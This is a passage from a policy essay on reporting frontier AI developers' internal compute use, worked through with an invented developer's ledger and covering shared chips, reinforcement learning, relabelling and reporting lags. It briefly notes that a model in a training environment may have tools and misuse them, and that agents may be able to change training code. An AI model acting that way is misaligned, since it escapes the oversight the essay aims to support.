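The filings required by the state laws would not show whether the developer uses nearly all of its chips for itself or almost none. A company that owes these filings has at least begun to train a frontier model. A full training run takes about 70 million hours at the speed assumed earlier, or 6% of this developer's yearly total. If the whole run took place in one year, staff use that year could be at most 94%, but the filings don't have to give the dates.

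The European figure helps more. If training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data all served one model, the Commission could work out that they took 30 million hours a month, leaving 70 million for everyone who uses finished models. The accounts, by contrast, would show 45% of compute spending under research, a category that includes the staff's agents.

Neither figure is enough alone, but subtracting the 30% from the 45% gives the answer, 15%. In practice the subtraction would be much rougher, because the training figure covers notified models and not the many experiments that led nowhere. If final runs took only about 23% of research compute, as at MiniMax, the Commission would know about 10 million of the 30 million hours, and staff and agents could have used anything up to 35%. The calculation also assumes that a dollar buys the same number of hours in every row.

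Government use is the main reason the broad share stays uncertain. If all 10 million government hours went to the US federal government at ordinary prices, it would supply about 18% of the developer's revenue, and the accounts would have to disclose a customer that large. A reader who correctly guessed the customer's identity could narrow the broad share to between 10% and 55%. If the hours were spread over several countries, the accounts might disclose nothing. Even Chan and colleagues' breakdown leaves a range of 35–90%, because it groups governments with other customers.

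The table omits the disclosure that California's experts recommended in November, because the disclosure's result would depend on how the state defined automating AI development. Even under the narrowest definition, an outside reader would have to estimate the developer's total. If that estimate were wrong by 20% in either direction, a report of 15 million hours could mean a share between 12.5% and 19%.

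### Hours that fit more than one row

Even the full question would not produce a single correct answer, because some hours belong in more than one row, or in none.

#### Staff and customers on the same chips

Suppose the invented developer runs all its finished models on one shared pool of 70 million hours. Customers need many more chips at midday than at night, so the chips are busy for only 56 million of those hours, and the other 14 million are spare capacity. Staff requests take 12 million of the busy hours.

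Dividing the spare hours in proportion to use gives the staff 15 million, the figure in the ledger. But the developer keeps the spare chips mainly so that customers don't have to wait, and assigning all the spare hours to customers lowers the staff's share of all compute to 12%. If the company had bought the extra chips for its agents and lent them to customers at busy times, assigning the spare hours to staff would raise the staff's share to 26%. Accountants face the same choice with any shared equipment, and they usually choose one method and keep to it. A regulator that wanted to compare companies would have to choose the method itself.

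#### Reinforcement learning

The ledger lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data together, at 20 million hours. Suppose 5 million of these hours go to producing synthetic data, 10 million to models attempting tasks in reinforcement learning, and 5 million to updating the parameters. A definition that counts only hours spent producing output would leave out the 5 million spent on updates and lower the broad share from 45% to 40%.

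Separating the two is hard because the same chips may alternate between attempting tasks and updating the model, and another model may grade the attempts, which is also inference. The attempts also matter for safety, because a model in a training environment may have tools and can misuse them. It seems better to report the whole run in its own row, with a separate line for the output-producing part where the developer can measure it, than to classify the run as either inference or training.

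#### Staff testing a product before release

Developers often give a new model to their staff before selling it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Staff who use the model for their ordinary work are both internal users and testers of a product for customers. They can complain, and the product team wants them to, but they may not be free to stop using the model.

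The ledger can count these hours as staff use and record separately that no customer could use the model. But the recorded hours on unsold models would fall when a model was released, even if engineers went on doing the same work. The invented developer spends 15 million hours a quarter on unsold models. If it released all of them halfway through the quarter, that figure would fall to 7.5 million.

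#### AI inside a consumer service

Some companies run AI on their users' material without anyone requesting it. Kwon and Casper list content moderation and the analysis of user behaviour as internal applications of frontier AI. They quote Elon Musk's plan for xAI's model Grok to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what to show people.

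The people affected are customers of the network, or at least of its advertisers, but they don't choose the model and can avoid it only by giving up the whole service. If the operator counts these hours as customer use, the argument that customers discipline AI will seem to apply to more AI use than it does. Counting them as internal use would put a feed that millions of people see in the same row as an engineer's coding assistant. These hours probably need their own row, as government use does.

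The amount of compute may also be small. Reading 100 million posts a day, at 1,000 tokens each, means processing 100 billion tokens. If a chip reads 5,000 tokens a second, this takes about 5,600 chip-hours a day, or 170,000 a month, which is 0.17% of the invented developer's total. Video would take far more.

#### Affiliates, contractors and other countries

The invented developer could set up a subsidiary for its research agents and sell it access to the models. The 15 million staff-and-agent hours would then look like sales to a customer. Companies must already leave out sales between their own subsidiaries when they report revenue for the whole group. A compute rule could likewise treat the group as one company and count those hours as internal use.

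That wouldn't catch a contractor. Suppose the developer hires an outside firm to produce training data, and the firm buys access to the developer's own model to do the work. The firm is a paying customer and could complain about bad output, but the money comes from the developer and the hours of use serve the developer's next model.

Companies might avoid the New York and EU rules by moving work abroad, because those rules depend on a connection to their territory. A rule that covered a corporate group's worldwide hours would remove this advantage, and companies' accounts already cover their worldwide operations. The regulator would still have trouble inspecting a cluster in another country.

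### What no ledger would include

Even complete and accurate reports from every covered developer would leave out companies below the thresholds, however heavily they used AI in their own research. The reports would also leave out private use of open-weight models. In the earlier hypothetical of a hundred banks and a million enthusiasts, that use would come to about 83 million hours a month, more than five times what the invented developer's staff and agents use.

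A count of hours also doesn't measure how much the work matters. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, although people there still use the models mostly as assistants. That effect could come from a small share of the company's chips. Weighting each hour by its importance would require judgments that companies would dispute one by one. Publishing the hours with a few facts about permissions and review seems more practical, such as how many of the hours went to agents that could change training code and what share of their changes a person checked.

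### Late figures

Quarterly figures describe a developer as it was some months ago. Suppose the share of compute used by the invented developer's staff and agents is 15% at the start of January and rises by ten points a month. By the end of March it is 45%, but the average for the quarter is 30%. On New York's filing schedule, that 30% figure could arrive at the end of April, when the share is 55%.

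Such a fast rise may be unusual, but the models change quickly. Anthropic completed the training of three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A developer could start using a new model and replace it before the first report on it was due. Monthly figures would reduce the delay, and a company that already tracks its chips by the week could produce them. Alternatively, the rules could keep the quarterly schedule but require an early report when the share moves by more than, say, ten percentage points in a month.

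### Relabelling

Once a figure has consequences, companies have a reason to change what goes into it. The easiest change for the invented developer would be to move agents' work into another row. Developers can train models on records of agents' work, so if this one saved its agents' records for that purpose, it could describe 10 million of its 15 million staff-and-agent hours as generating synthetic data. The staff-and-agent share would fall from 15% to 5%, and the broad share would remain 45%. The description wouldn't be plainly false if the developer did later train on some of the records, so a penalty for false statements might not apply.

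How companies relabel their work would depend on the rule. A limit on capabilities research would encourage them to call their work safety research, while a limit on unreleased models might lead them to offer each model to a single friendly customer. A company that wants to impress investors might instead exaggerate by describing ordinary software use as automated research.

Internal hours are much harder to hide by reporting them as customer use, because customers bring in revenue. Anthropic's revenue of about $6.80 per dollar of serving cost would come to about $13 for each $1.95 chip-hour. If the invented developer earned as much and reported 10 million internal hours as sales, its accounts for that month should show about $133 million more revenue than they do. An auditor who compared the reported hours with revenue would notice the gap, unless the developer claimed that the hours had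 gone to free users.

For this reason, the share of compute that doesn't serve paying customers is probably the safest figure to regulate, though it is a cruder measure of internal use. The narrower rows would still be useful if the regulator asked about sudden shifts between them. Listed companies that reorganise their segments generally have to restate earlier results on the new basis. Developers that change how they classify compute could likewise restate the previous four quarters, so that readers could see whether the work had changed or only its label.
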